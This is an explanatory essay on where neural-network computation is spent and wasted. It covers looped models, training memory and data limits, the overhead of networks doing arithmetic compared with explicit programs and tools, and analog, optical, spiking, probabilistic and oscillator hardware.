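A looped model can use less computation on easy tokens than on hard ones. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the Ouro models, which send a token through the same stack of layers repeatedly and learn when to stop, so easy tokens can leave after fewer passes. Reusing the layers also gives the model more depth without more weights.

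However, each loop produces its own keys and values, so the cache grows with the number of loops. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) reports shrinking Ouro's cache by a factor of 10.7 while keeping more than 96% of the original accuracy. Extra loops also don't reliably improve answers, according to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026). The Ouro models in the cache experiment have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, so it's unclear whether looping would save anything in a model a thousand times larger.

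Leading models already spend more computation on hard problems by writing longer chains of reasoning. Kimi K3, for instance, has low, high and maximum settings for this. Varying the effort this way takes a lot of computation and memory, since every extra token passes through all the layers and adds to the cache.

### What training has to remember

To adjust a weight, the training program needs the input that the weight received. The edge detector's first weight multiplied a pixel of brightness 200, so raising the weight by 0.01 would raise the neuron's total by 2. With a pixel of brightness 10, the same change would add only 0.1. The program therefore has to store these intermediate values, called activations, from the forward pass until it has worked back to the layer that used them.

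Kimi K3 has 93 layers and uses vectors of 7,168 numbers. Storing one vector per layer, at 16 bits per number, would take 93 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 megabytes, per token. A training batch of a million tokens would need 1.3 terabytes, almost as much as the model's finished weights, and real training stores several vectors per layer.

The usual remedy is to discard some activations and recompute them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise training compute from 6 to 8 FLOPs per weight. DeepSeek's software for training V4 lets engineers choose exactly which values to recompute, so they can pick ones that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. A finished model doesn't have this problem, because it can discard each layer's activations as it goes, apart from the attention cache.

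### Learning from trillions of tokens

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Someone who read and heard 50,000 words a day for 20 years, a generous assumption, would take in 365 million words, or about half a billion tokens. The model's training data is roughly 90,000 times larger. The comparison is inexact because a person also learns by seeing and acting, and nobody knows as many facts or languages as a large model. But even a much smaller gap would matter, because training compute is proportional to the number of tokens.

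The supply of text also constrains training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by 3% each year, while the computation spent on training quadruples each year. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text. The gains from further passes fade quickly.

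Kim and colleagues tried to get more out of a fixed 200 million tokens, which is less than the person in the example takes in. With standard settings, too many passes over the text made their models worse at predicting new text, because the models began to memorise the old text. A model with 1.4 billion weights also did worse than one with 600 million. Pulling the weights towards zero about 30 times as strongly as usual fixed both problems, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The researchers estimate that, in the limit of very large models and very many of them, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well as these two changes combined.

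That saving is small next to a factor of 90,000, and achieving it takes more computation. But the finished system can need little computation to run. Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate eight others, and it kept 83% of the benefit. They expect the gains to continue with more data, but they tested only small models.

Some other remedies change how much data a model needs. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts memorise repeated text more readily than dense models, so a design that saves arithmetic can worsen a data shortage. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* cites evidence that diffusion models learn better than conventional ones when data is scarce.

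### Savings that hold in the largest models

Kimi K3 is the best public test of whether these designs work near the frontier, because it combines a mixture of experts with 69 linear-attention layers and 24 ordinary attention layers. In July 2026 it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 67.5 against their 73.0 and 70.0. It trails both models overall, according to its developer (Kimi, 2026). The company estimates that the new design, together with better data and training methods, gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computation as Kimi K2 did.

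Mixtures of experts and more efficient attention work in models with nearly three trillion weights, and speculative decoding works in models with more than one trillion. Looped models and the data-saving methods have so far worked only in small models. Diffusion models have reached 100 billion weights and have paying customers, but they have no results that match those of the best models.

All of these designs still rely on neural networks. Routers, indexers, looped layers and most draft models consist of weights set by gradient descent. The closest thing to an exception is n-gram drafting, in which an ordinary program looks for a repeated phrase in the text and proposes the words that followed it last time. In tests with two small models, Liu and colleagues found that this method beat trained draft models at code editing, because edited code repeats much of the original. But a neural network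 still has to check every token the program proposes.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also contains a conventional data structure, a set of large lookup tables. The model finds entries in them by applying a fixed formula, written by a programmer, to the last two to four tokens. The tables hold 196 billion numbers learned in training, in addition to the model's other weights.

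## What a neural network leaves unused in a digital computer

The lookup tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are unusual for a language model, because the model reads them by address, much as an ordinary program would.

A digital processor can add large integers without error, read any memory location by its address, and choose its next instruction based on a result (branching). It can also take billions of steps per second, one after another. Running a neural network uses all these abilities, but only to compute weighted sums and simple functions of them. The network itself has no instruction for adding two integers or reading a given address. If a task requires either operation, training has to build an imitation of it from weighted sums, even though the processor can do it directly in about a nanosecond.

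Chawla and Dhiman (2026) point out in *LM2* that the 16-bit format bfloat16 can't represent some integers above 256, such as 257. An ordinary processor represents every integer exactly into the quintillions.

### Serial numbers instead of sets of neurons

The brain may label each thing it knows by activating a random, sparse set of neurons from a large pool. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives this as an example of a mechanism that a programmer might not want to copy, because a computer could instead give each thing a serial number.

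Suppose the pool has 10,000 neurons and each label activates 200 of them. A label written with one bit per neuron takes 10,000 bits, so a processor that handles 64 bits at a time needs at least 157 steps to compare two labels. A serial number that distinguishes a million things takes 20 bits, and the processor can compare two serial numbers with one instruction.

Neurons have no addresses, and they are noisy. If 200 neurons represent a label and ten of them fail to fire, the other 190 still identify it, because two random sets of 200 share only about four neurons on average. Digital memory hardly needs such protection. Nobody knows whether the brain works this way, but if it does, a neuron-by-neuron simulation would use most of its computation compensating for limitations that digital computers don't have.

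The serial number does lose information if the sets of neurons aren't random. If "dog" and "wolf" activate many of the same neurons, the overlap indicates how similar they are. Language models start with a serial number for each token, its entry number in a vocabulary list, and then replace it with a vector. In Kimi K3, a token that 20 bits could identify becomes 7,168 numbers, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. Unlike account numbers, most words need a vector because related words get similar vectors, which lets the model apply what it learned about one word to another.

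### Addition by trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37 because the count starts again at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with their answers. The network first memorised these, then learned to answer the other pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes through the data.

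The weights showed that the network had learned to add by rotating. The number 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn, and 50 becomes 50/113. Together they make 150/113 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 37/113. A whole turn doesn't change the direction, so the network never has to check whether the sum has reached 113.

The network represents each rotation by its sine and cosine. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The first step turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and feed-forward parts then combine them using the identities from school trigonometry:

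cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies, and the right answer, 37, gets the highest total. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

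The published dimensions are enough to count the operations. The network uses vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads of 32 numbers each, and 512 feed-forward neurons:

| Part of the network | Multiply-adds per token |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices: 4 × 128 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Feed-forward part: 2 × 128 × 512 | 131,072 |
| Scores for 113 answers: 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | 211,072 |

The input has three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), so one sum takes about 633,000 multiply-adds, or 1.27 million FLOPs. Skipping the unused results for a and b would reduce this to about 550,000 FLOPs.

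An explicit program adds the two numbers, compares the total with 113, and subtracts 113 if necessary. That is three operations, so the network's representation overhead is about 420,000. The network also has about 227,000 weights, while a table of all the answers would have only 12,769 entries.

The trigonometric method accounts for only part of the overhead. A program that implemented it directly, with the sines and cosines in a table, would need about 2,300 operations, mostly to score the 113 answers. So the method multiplies the number of operations by roughly 760, and carrying it out with full-sized matrices multiplies it by another 550.

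The energy gap is much smaller, because a GPU's matrix operations each use far less energy than a processor's separate instructions. A fully loaded B200 uses about half a picojoule per 16-bit operation, so the network would need at least 660,000 picojoules per sum. Three instructions at 250 picojoules each, Dally's figure for an older Arm processor, would use 750. The network would therefore still use nearly 900 times as much energy, and probably more, because its small matrices would probably not keep the GPU fully busy.

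In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer transformer learned to multiply on the same 113-hour clock by turning multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on this clock. To multiply 9 by 27, which are 3² and 3³, you add the exponents and look up 3⁵, which is 17. Earlier researchers had thought the network used a messier method, because they analysed it with the mathematics that suits addition. A program needs only one multiplication and one remainder operation to get the same answer.

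### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models have also developed their own methods of arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, traced how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel processes. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other works out the last digit with "lookup table" features, patterns of activity that work like entries in a memorised table. One such feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

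This method doesn't need an exact estimate, but if the estimate is off by more than five, the answer will be wrong by ten. A processor's adder avoids this error by computing each carry exactly.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but a model with 100 billion active weights, about as many as Kimi K3, needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. A digital computer can add two numbers in one operation, so a model that gives the sum in a single token uses about 200 billion times as many. This comparison is rather unfair, because the model also has to interpret the question and can answer questions on other subjects, such as history. But the computation per token doesn't fall once the model has interpreted the task. If it adds up a column of 1,000 figures and writes down each subtotal, it needs at least another 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for each one.

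With four-bit weights, a B200 needs about 6 milliseconds to read this model's active weights and produce one token for one user. In that time, a single 3 GHz processor core can do nearly 19 million additions, each using the result of the one before.

### Computers built inside transformers

Some researchers have tried to give a transformer the abilities of a processor by calculating suitable weights instead of training them. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer can act as a general-purpose computer if its output is fed back in as input. The design needed ten layers to carry out one type of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result isn't positive. In principle, that instruction is enough to write any program, given unlimited memory.

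*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended this to 22 types of instruction in eight layers and includes a compiler for a subset of C. About 99.9% of its weights are zero. Subtracting one eight-bit number from another takes 48 neurons, six for each bit. Each pass through the network executes one instruction and takes about 10 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card.

Loom therefore runs at about 100 instructions per second, while the 6502 chip of the 1970s ran a few hundred thousand. The game Snake needs about 84 instructions per move, or 0.8 seconds, and a simple shooting game needs about 500 per frame, or five seconds. Turkcan also wrote an ordinary interpreter that executes the same instructions without the transformer. It gives identical results and is fast enough for interactive games.

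*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a faster version built by Percepta, an AI company. This version is a small transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which compilers can translate C programs. The model writes out each step of the program as tokens, using at most five per instruction. It produces more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU, or at least 6,000 instructions per second, and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

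The speed comes from a cheaper form of attention, in which each head uses keys of only two numbers. The item at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a query for address i is (i, 1), so the score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when the item's position j equals the address i. For address 5, the items at 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Because the scores rise to a single peak, a program can find the highest-scoring item among a million in about 20 steps. But the CPU running the transformer can already read memory by address.

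In Tzamos's system, the CPU emulates a neural network by multiplying matrices, and that network emulates a processor by writing out tokens. If the CPU ran the WebAssembly program directly, at 3 GHz and one instruction per clock cycle, the program would run up to 500,000 times faster.

Chawla and Dhiman describe an even longer chain, in which a GPU runs a neural network that imitates a processor, which runs another neural network. A programmer built the processor, QwenPU, into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, and it runs a tiny language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories. Qwen3.5-4B processes about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that each of those passes performs about six of the tiny model's weight operations.

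Chawla and Dhiman removed the processor in the middle by building a story-writing network directly into the layers of a larger model. The larger model uses one token per character of the story, compared with about 25,000 for QwenPU. They warn that this ratio isn't a speedup, because the two systems differ in size and design. The story-writing network had to use restricted whole-number arithmetic to fit, and it predicts text less well, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 (lower is better).

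Theoretical work suggests that some overhead comes from the transformer's design, though it needn't be this large. In the construction in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of program steps multiplied by the number of bits in each machine word. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with a separate group of attention heads for every line of the program. All the groups work at every step, even though only one line needs to run. A processor avoids this by branching, so it fetches only the instruction it needs.

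Percepta's main argument for running programs inside the model is that every step is visible, whereas an external tool returns only an answer. But an ordinary interpreter can also record every step, so this isn't much of an advantage. A better reason, suggested by @austegard.com in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, is that gradient descent could train the rest of the model through the calculation. However, exact lookups switch abruptly between items, so they provide little useful gradient unless the designer makes the switch gradual.

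The same post shows how hard such a machine is to train. It describes a version of Percepta's idea with 12 types of instruction and 964 weights, which were calculated rather than trained. This version matched an ordinary interpreter on every test program. A transformer trained to do the same job got at most 39 of 50 programs completely right. It learned to fetch the correct numbers but often failed to add them. Gradient descent didn't find exact addition, although the transformer could represent it.

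### Letting the computer do the computing

The practical solution is to let the model use the computer it already runs on. The model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's text. Many AI systems now work this way, and also call calculators, databases and search engines.

Luyu Gao, Aman Madaan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured the benefit in 2022 with Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code. Codex solved about 66% of school mathematics problems when it reasoned in words and 72% when it wrote Python programs. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, Codex solved only 23% in words but still solved 61% with programs. This shows that the benefit comes from having the computer do the arithmetic. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so the gap on such problems should be smaller today.

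Tools save computation only when the calculation is long. To add 36 and 59, a model might write 15 tokens of code, which takes more computation than writing "95". But for the Sudoku, three minutes of output at Percepta's speed is about 5 million tokens, and a model with 100 billion active weights would need 10¹⁸ FLOPs to write them. The same model could write a 1,000-token solver with 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, about 5,000 times fewer, and a CPU could then run the solver in well under a second.

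A model with a tool still has to decide what to compute. Python does exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so when Codex failed 28% of the original problems, it had nearly always written the wrong program. The model also has to recognise when to use a tool. Chawla and Dhiman tested this with 60 messages, 30 of which asked for a story. The version built on a model with 0.8 billion weights sent all 30 to the story generator, but it also sent four others, including requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower. The version with 4 billion weights made no mistakes.

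All these decisions still require the network's full computation for each token. So do the small sums and comparisons needed to produce a single token, because the model can't normally stop partway through its layers to call a tool.

### Why recognising a face is different

Modular addition has such a large representation overhead because one short rule covers all 12,769 cases, while the network has to store and process far more numbers than the rule contains. Sorting, bookkeeping and checking a Sudoku also follow short rules, and programmers already know the rules for all of these tasks.

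Nobody knows a short rule for recognising a face. The same person looks different in another light, from another angle or ten years later, so a program would need a lot of information about how faces vary. It would also have to weigh many weak clues, such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw. A programmer could write that as a weighted sum, but the result would look a lot like a neural network.

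The size of the input also limits how much an explicit program could save. The object-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOPs on an image of 260 × 260 pixels, or about 200,000 numbers at three colour values per pixel. Any program that uses each number at least once needs at least 200,000 operations, so the network's overhead relative to such a program is at most a factor of about 5,000, compared with 420,000 for modular addition. The true figure is probably much lower, because using each number only once is unlikely to be enough to recognise an object.

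*Program-as-Weights* (2026) deals with everyday tasks of this kind, such as spotting the important lines in a computer's log or ranking search results by what the user meant. A large model turns a description of the task into a small set of weights, which a model with 0.6 billion weights uses to do the job. The smaller model matched a 32-billion-weight model that was given the task as a prompt, and used about a fiftieth of the memory. The saving comes from using a smaller network, not from finding explicit rules.

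Many tasks contain both kinds of work. To split a restaurant bill from a photograph, a phone has to read smudged digits on creased paper and work out which numbers are prices. A neural network is a good choice for that part, but adding up the prices takes one instruction per line of the bill.

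## Analog, spiking and probabilistic hardware

Digital chips compute a neural network's weighted sums bit by bit. Other kinds of hardware get the sums more directly, from electric currents, light or random noise. Their developers promise to cut energy use by factors of 100 to 10,000, but most of these figures come from simulations or projections, and the few chips that researchers have measured save far less.

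### Multiplying with Ohm's law

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a small resistive device at each crossing. The device's conductance, meaning how easily current passes through it, represents a weight. To run a layer, the chip applies a voltage to each row to represent an input. Ohm's law does the multiplication, because the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage. All the currents in a column flow into one wire, where they add up:

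I_j = Σ G_ij V_i

Here V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance where row i meets column j, and I_j is the total current out of column j. A single read gives the weighted sums for every neuron in the layer without moving the weights.

In the edge detector, the first neuron multiplies its two pixels by 1 and −1 and subtracts 50. Suppose brightnesses of 200 and 90 become 0.20 and 0.09 volts, and a weight of 1 becomes a conductance of 10 microsiemens. A conductance can't be negative, so the neuron gets two columns, one for positive weights and one for negative ones. The positive column carries 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 microamps. The negative column carries 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 microamps from the other pixel, plus 0.5 from a row that supplies the bias of −50. A circuit subtracts the negative column's current from the positive column's, leaving 0.6 microamps, which represents the correct total of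 60.

Fischer and colleagues call this kind of addition thermodynamically "free" because the chip needs no adders, but the currents still produce heat. A device at 0.20 volts and 10 microsiemens dissipates V²G, or 0.4 microwatts. A 10-nanosecond read takes 4 femtojoules and a 100-nanosecond read takes 40, compared with Nvidia's 10 femtojoules for a digital four-bit multiply-add. Analog multiplication therefore doesn't use much less energy than a good digital multiplier. The crossbar saves energy mainly by not fetching weights. Fetching one four-bit weight from HBM4 takes about 12,000 femtojoules, and digital chips with hardwired weights avoid that fetch too.

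### Noise, drift and converters

If the first device in the example is made 3% too conductive, its current is 2.06 microamps, and the neuron's total becomes 66 instead of 60. The error grows to 10% because the neuron subtracts two similar numbers. Electrical noise adds another error that changes with every read.

Some devices also change with age. Phase-change memory stores a weight in a tiny spot of material that is partly crystal and partly glass, and its conductance falls roughly as a power of time:

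G(t) = G₀ (t/t₀)^−ν

With ν = 0.05, a typical value, the conductance drops by about 11% each time the device's age grows tenfold. Scaling up the chip's outputs can correct the average drop but not the differences between devices.

The rest of the computer is usually digital, so converters have to turn each column's current into a number. Suppose a crossbar has 256 rows and 256 columns, and each eight-bit conversion takes 2 picojoules, a plausible figure for a good design. Reading all the columns then takes 512 picojoules, or 7.8 femtojoules for each of the 65,536 multiply-adds, which is nearly as much as Nvidia's whole digital multiply-add takes.

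Eight bits also aren't enough for an exact answer, because a sum of 256 products of four-bit numbers can need 16 bits. In a converter limited by thermal noise, each extra bit quadruples the energy, so ten-bit conversions would take about 125 femtojoules per multiply-add. A larger crossbar spreads the energy of each conversion over more multiplications, but its sums cover a wider range and need more bits for the same precision.

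Analog chips do better when the input comes from a sensor, because they can process the signal before it is digitised. According to Fischer and colleagues, converters and digital signal processing use most of the energy in some sensing systems.

### Language models on analog arrays

In 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported that a chip with 35 million phase-change devices performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Five of these chips together held the 45 million weights of a speech-recognition network, which was almost as accurate as the software version.

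Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second and 700 watts, or 2.8 trillion per watt. Dally's figure of 9 trillion is higher than these ratings imply. A fully loaded H100 therefore uses about 4.4 times as much energy per operation as the analog chip. A B200 doing four-bit arithmetic reaches about 7.7 trillion per watt at its rated power, which cuts the ratio to 1.6. Both GPUs benefit from a much newer manufacturing process. The gap is far larger for a single user, because the H100's memory can then supply weights for less than 7 trillion operations per second, or about 0.01 trillion per watt if the chip draws full power. The analog chip doesn't need a batch, so it could be more than 1,000 times as efficient.

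Capacity is the obstacle for analog chips. IBM's network used about three devices per weight. At that ratio, Llama 3.1 8B would fill about 700 of IBM's chips, whereas Taalas fits the same model on one digital chip.

Larger language models have so far run only on simulated analog hardware. In 2025, Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich made what they call analog foundation models by retraining two small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. They added random errors to the weights during retraining so that the models learned to tolerate noise. With simulated analog noise, the models were about as accurate as digital versions with four-bit weights and eight-bit inputs. The study did not measure energy savings.

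Nathan Leroux and colleagues, mostly at the German research centre Jülich, designed hardware for attention instead, also in 2025. The attention cache changes with every token, and phase-change devices wear out and are slow to write. The Jülich design uses gain cells, which store a value as charge on a capacitor and are quick to rewrite. The charge leaks away, but a layer that attends only to recent tokens can let old entries fade. In simulation, a model adapted to this hardware performed about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers project that attention would use up to 10,000 times less energy than on a GPU and run up to 100 times faster. The saving applies only to attention, so if attention takes a fifth of the model's total energy, the total would fall by at most 20%.

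### Computing with light

An optical processor represents inputs as the brightness or phase of light, applies weights by weakening or delaying each beam, and uses detectors to add up the resulting light. Jung and colleagues list its advantages as speeds of 10 gigahertz or more, low power use and the ability to carry several signals in one channel.

In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published measurements in Nature from an optical processor that ran standard networks, including the language model BERT, almost as accurately as digital hardware. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, while Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists up to 1.4 trillion for the H100. The electronics used about 98% of the power, so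 more efficient optics would save little power.

Optics may do better when the output is also light. Optics & Photonics News' *Photonics Takes the Energy Out of AI* describes an image generator by Aydogan Ozcan and colleagues that produced handwritten digits, butterflies and faces similar in quality to those from digital models. A small digital network still has to prepare the pattern of light that enters the device.

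### Chips that wait for spikes

A spiking chip saves energy by doing almost no work when its neurons aren't firing. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals and sends a spike when the total passes a threshold. Each receiving neuron then adds the connection's weight to its own total. The two best-known spiking chips, Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 from Dresden and Manchester, are digital, so they avoid analog noise and drift.

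Spikes replace multiplications with additions, but a neuron may need several spikes to convey one number. At eight bits, an addition takes about a third of the energy of a multiply-add, so spiking saves energy on arithmetic only if a neuron sends fewer than about three spikes per number on average. The chip must also look up weights again for each spike. Loihi 2 reduces this problem by letting a spike carry an integer.

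Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2 in 2025. In preliminary measurements, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small Nvidia GPU and used half the energy. Unlike those transformers, the model had weights of −1, 0 and 1 and no ordinary attention, so the chip may not account for all of the improvement. Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues had earlier run a language model on SpiNNaker2. Their model used less energy than conventional hardware when processing one input at a time, but only matched the accuracy of an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced.

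A factor of two is small compared with the gains promised in this field, and mixtures of experts already let GPUs skip most of a model's weights.

### Random bits in Extropic's Z1

Extropic, an American startup, builds chips from probabilistic bits, or pbits. A pbit uses the electrical noise in its transistors to flip at random between two values, here −1 and +1, and signals from its neighbours shift the odds. If x is the weighted sum of those signals plus a bias, the pbit's average value is

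tanh(x)

an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With x = 0.5, for example, the pbit is at +1 about 73% of the time and averages 0.46. So the average behaves like the output of an artificial neuron, while the single values are useful for programs that need random samples.

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) lists 269,568 pbits for its Z1 chip, each linked to 16 neighbours. That would make about 2.16 million links, ten times the 215,904 coupling parameters it also lists. The chip takes more than 50 million samples per second and uses less than a watt. Extropic has completed the design and plans early access in 2027. It projects savings of up to 10,000 times over GPUs for suitable programs, which its compiler would translate into networks of pbits. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) explains that this translation is approximate.

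Language models are harder to adapt to this hardware. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) redesigns the transformer, replacing attention with a more local operation. In the part that runs on Z1, each output depends on only four inputs, and the weights are four-bit. An FPGA, a reprogrammable digital chip, runs the rest. Extropic estimates that the two chips together would be over 100 times as energy-efficient as an H100.

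The published specifications allow a rough estimate of the energy the pbits use. If every pbit gives 50 million samples per second, each sample takes at most 74 femtojoules. Averaging 100 samples takes at most 7.4 picojoules and gives a typical error of up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. With four inputs per pbit, that is up to 1.9 picojoules per multiply-add, or 185 times Nvidia's figure for four-bit digital arithmetic, but about a sixth of the energy needed to fetch a four-bit weight from HBM4 for one user. A model that tolerates more noise could use fewer samples, but halving the error takes four times as many.

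MindStudio's *Extropic Z1* reports that the companion chip uses over 95% of the system's energy, and that the sparse models need about ten times as much computation as GPT-2 for the same quality. If the energy figure is right, making Z1 itself perfectly efficient would save less than 5% of the total.

The design of Z1T-0, the model Extropic released, makes a large share plausible. mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)* describes a model with about 1.24 billion weights. Two tables of 50,257 × 12,288 numbers, which turn tokens into vectors and back, account for 1.235 billion of them. That leaves less than 1% of the weights for the sparse connections that suit Z1. The model has four layers and writes short, repetitive text.

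The H100 is also an old baseline, dating from 2022. If efficiency improves by 40% per year, the trend reported by Epoch AI, digital chips would be about five times as efficient as the H100 by 2027. NVIDIA advertises up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt for its GB300 system over the H100's generation, though that is its best case, for a much larger model. A 100-fold advantage over an H100 could therefore be far smaller against the hardware Z1 will compete with.

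### Oscillators that settle into a picture

Unconventional AI, founded by the former Databricks executive Naveen Rao, wants to compute with oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave. Connected oscillators pull each other towards a shared rhythm. In the Kuramoto model, the angle θ_i of each oscillator in its cycle changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where ω_i is its natural speed and K_ij is the strength of its link to oscillator j. Take two oscillators whose speeds differ by 1 radian per second, joined by a link of strength 1. They lock together where 2 sin(d) = 1, with one leading the other by d = 30 degrees. Training adjusts the links and speeds so that thousands of oscillators settle into useful patterns of angles.

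The company released Un-0, an image generator that works on this principle, in June 2026. It starts with most oscillators at random angles and a small group at set angles that represent a category, such as shoes. The small group pulls the others towards a pattern, and a conventional decoder turns their angles into an image (Live Science, *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, 2026).

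All these oscillators are simulated. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reports that Unconventional AI has no physical chip, and the company's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes the thousandfold energy saving as a goal.

Un-0's image quality is a real but modest result. The usual measure, Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). With 16,384 oscillators, Un-0 scored 6.74 on ImageNet 64×64, a benchmark of small photographs. Nvidia researchers had reached 1.36 with a digital model in 2022. The Next Web's comparison with state-of-the-art models is therefore too generous, and the company behind Un-0 says that conventional generators are still better.

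Scaling up may be difficult because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of oscillators. On CIFAR-10, a set of even smaller images, going from 1,024 to 4,096 oscillators improved the FID by about a fifth, from 11.01 to 8.76. If every oscillator connects to every other, this required 16 times as many links. A model with 16,384 oscillators would then have 268 million links, which is consistent with the 322 million parameters that Ramesh (2026), in *Naveen Rao’s startup launches oscillator-based AI model Un-0*, gives for the largest version. A GPU can simulate the links with matrix multiplications, but a chip would need physical connections.

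Existing oscillator hardware is well short of this. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2022 circuit with 1,968 oscillators. Physicists led by IIT Bhubaneswar have synchronised more than 105,000 magnetic oscillators in 45 nanoseconds (Leong, 2026, *105,000 Synced Nano-Oscillators Offer Blazing-Fast Silicon Transistor Alternative*), but synchronising oscillators doesn't require millions of separately adjustable links.

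In many physical systems, writing and calibrating those links takes more effort than changing a setting on each oscillator. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) therefore keeps the links fixed and uses only the oscillators' individual settings to select the kind of image. Its large efficiency gain is also a projection, and the design has not yet been tested on real hardware.

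### Mortal computation

Most of these projects try to make imprecise hardware behave like the mathematical network. In his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that engineers could stop trying to do this. On digital computers, weights can outlive the machine they run on, because every chip of the same type carries out instructions in the same way. Hinton called this immortality and argued that it requires precise manufacturing and circuits that use a lot of power.

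A "mortal" computer would be cheap, imprecise and different from every other. It would learn weights that suit the quirks of its own hardware. Those weights would be useless in another device, so its knowledge would be lost when the device failed.

Ordinary training needs an accurate model of what the network computes, which nobody would have for such a device. Hinton's alternative trains each layer separately, adjusting its weights to produce high activity for real examples and low activity for fake ones. In his small experiments, this worked somewhat less well than ordinary training.

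Mortal computers also can't copy weights to each other. One would have to teach another by example, which Hinton considers very slow. In later talks he estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, about as many as 1.3 billion sentences carry.

Digital copies can also learn from different data at the same time and then average the changes to their weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. A single device would need about 105 years to learn from them all at 10,000 tokens per second. Ten thousand identical copies could do it in about four days, ignoring communication time. Hinton came to think that this ability might make digital intelligence superior to biological intelligence, despite its energy use.

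Analog hardware doesn't have to be fully mortal. IBM's noise-tolerant models could in principle run on any chip with similar noise. Fischer and colleagues describe a compromise where developers train a digital model of the device and then transfer the weights, but accurate transfer usually requires calibrating that model to the individual device. The more a network relies on one device's peculiarities, the harder it is to copy to another. Nobody has built a large mortal computer, so how much energy it would save is still a guess.

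### Does independence from the hardware waste energy?

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) argues that the waste is unavoidable. A system is "practically medium independent" if a formal description accounts for everything it is known to do and people could feasibly run that description on a fundamentally different material. This is only possible if most of the original material's physical details don't matter. Those details then carry no information, so the system wastes some of its material's capacity. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain must depend heavily on its living cells, because evolution would have selected against such waste.

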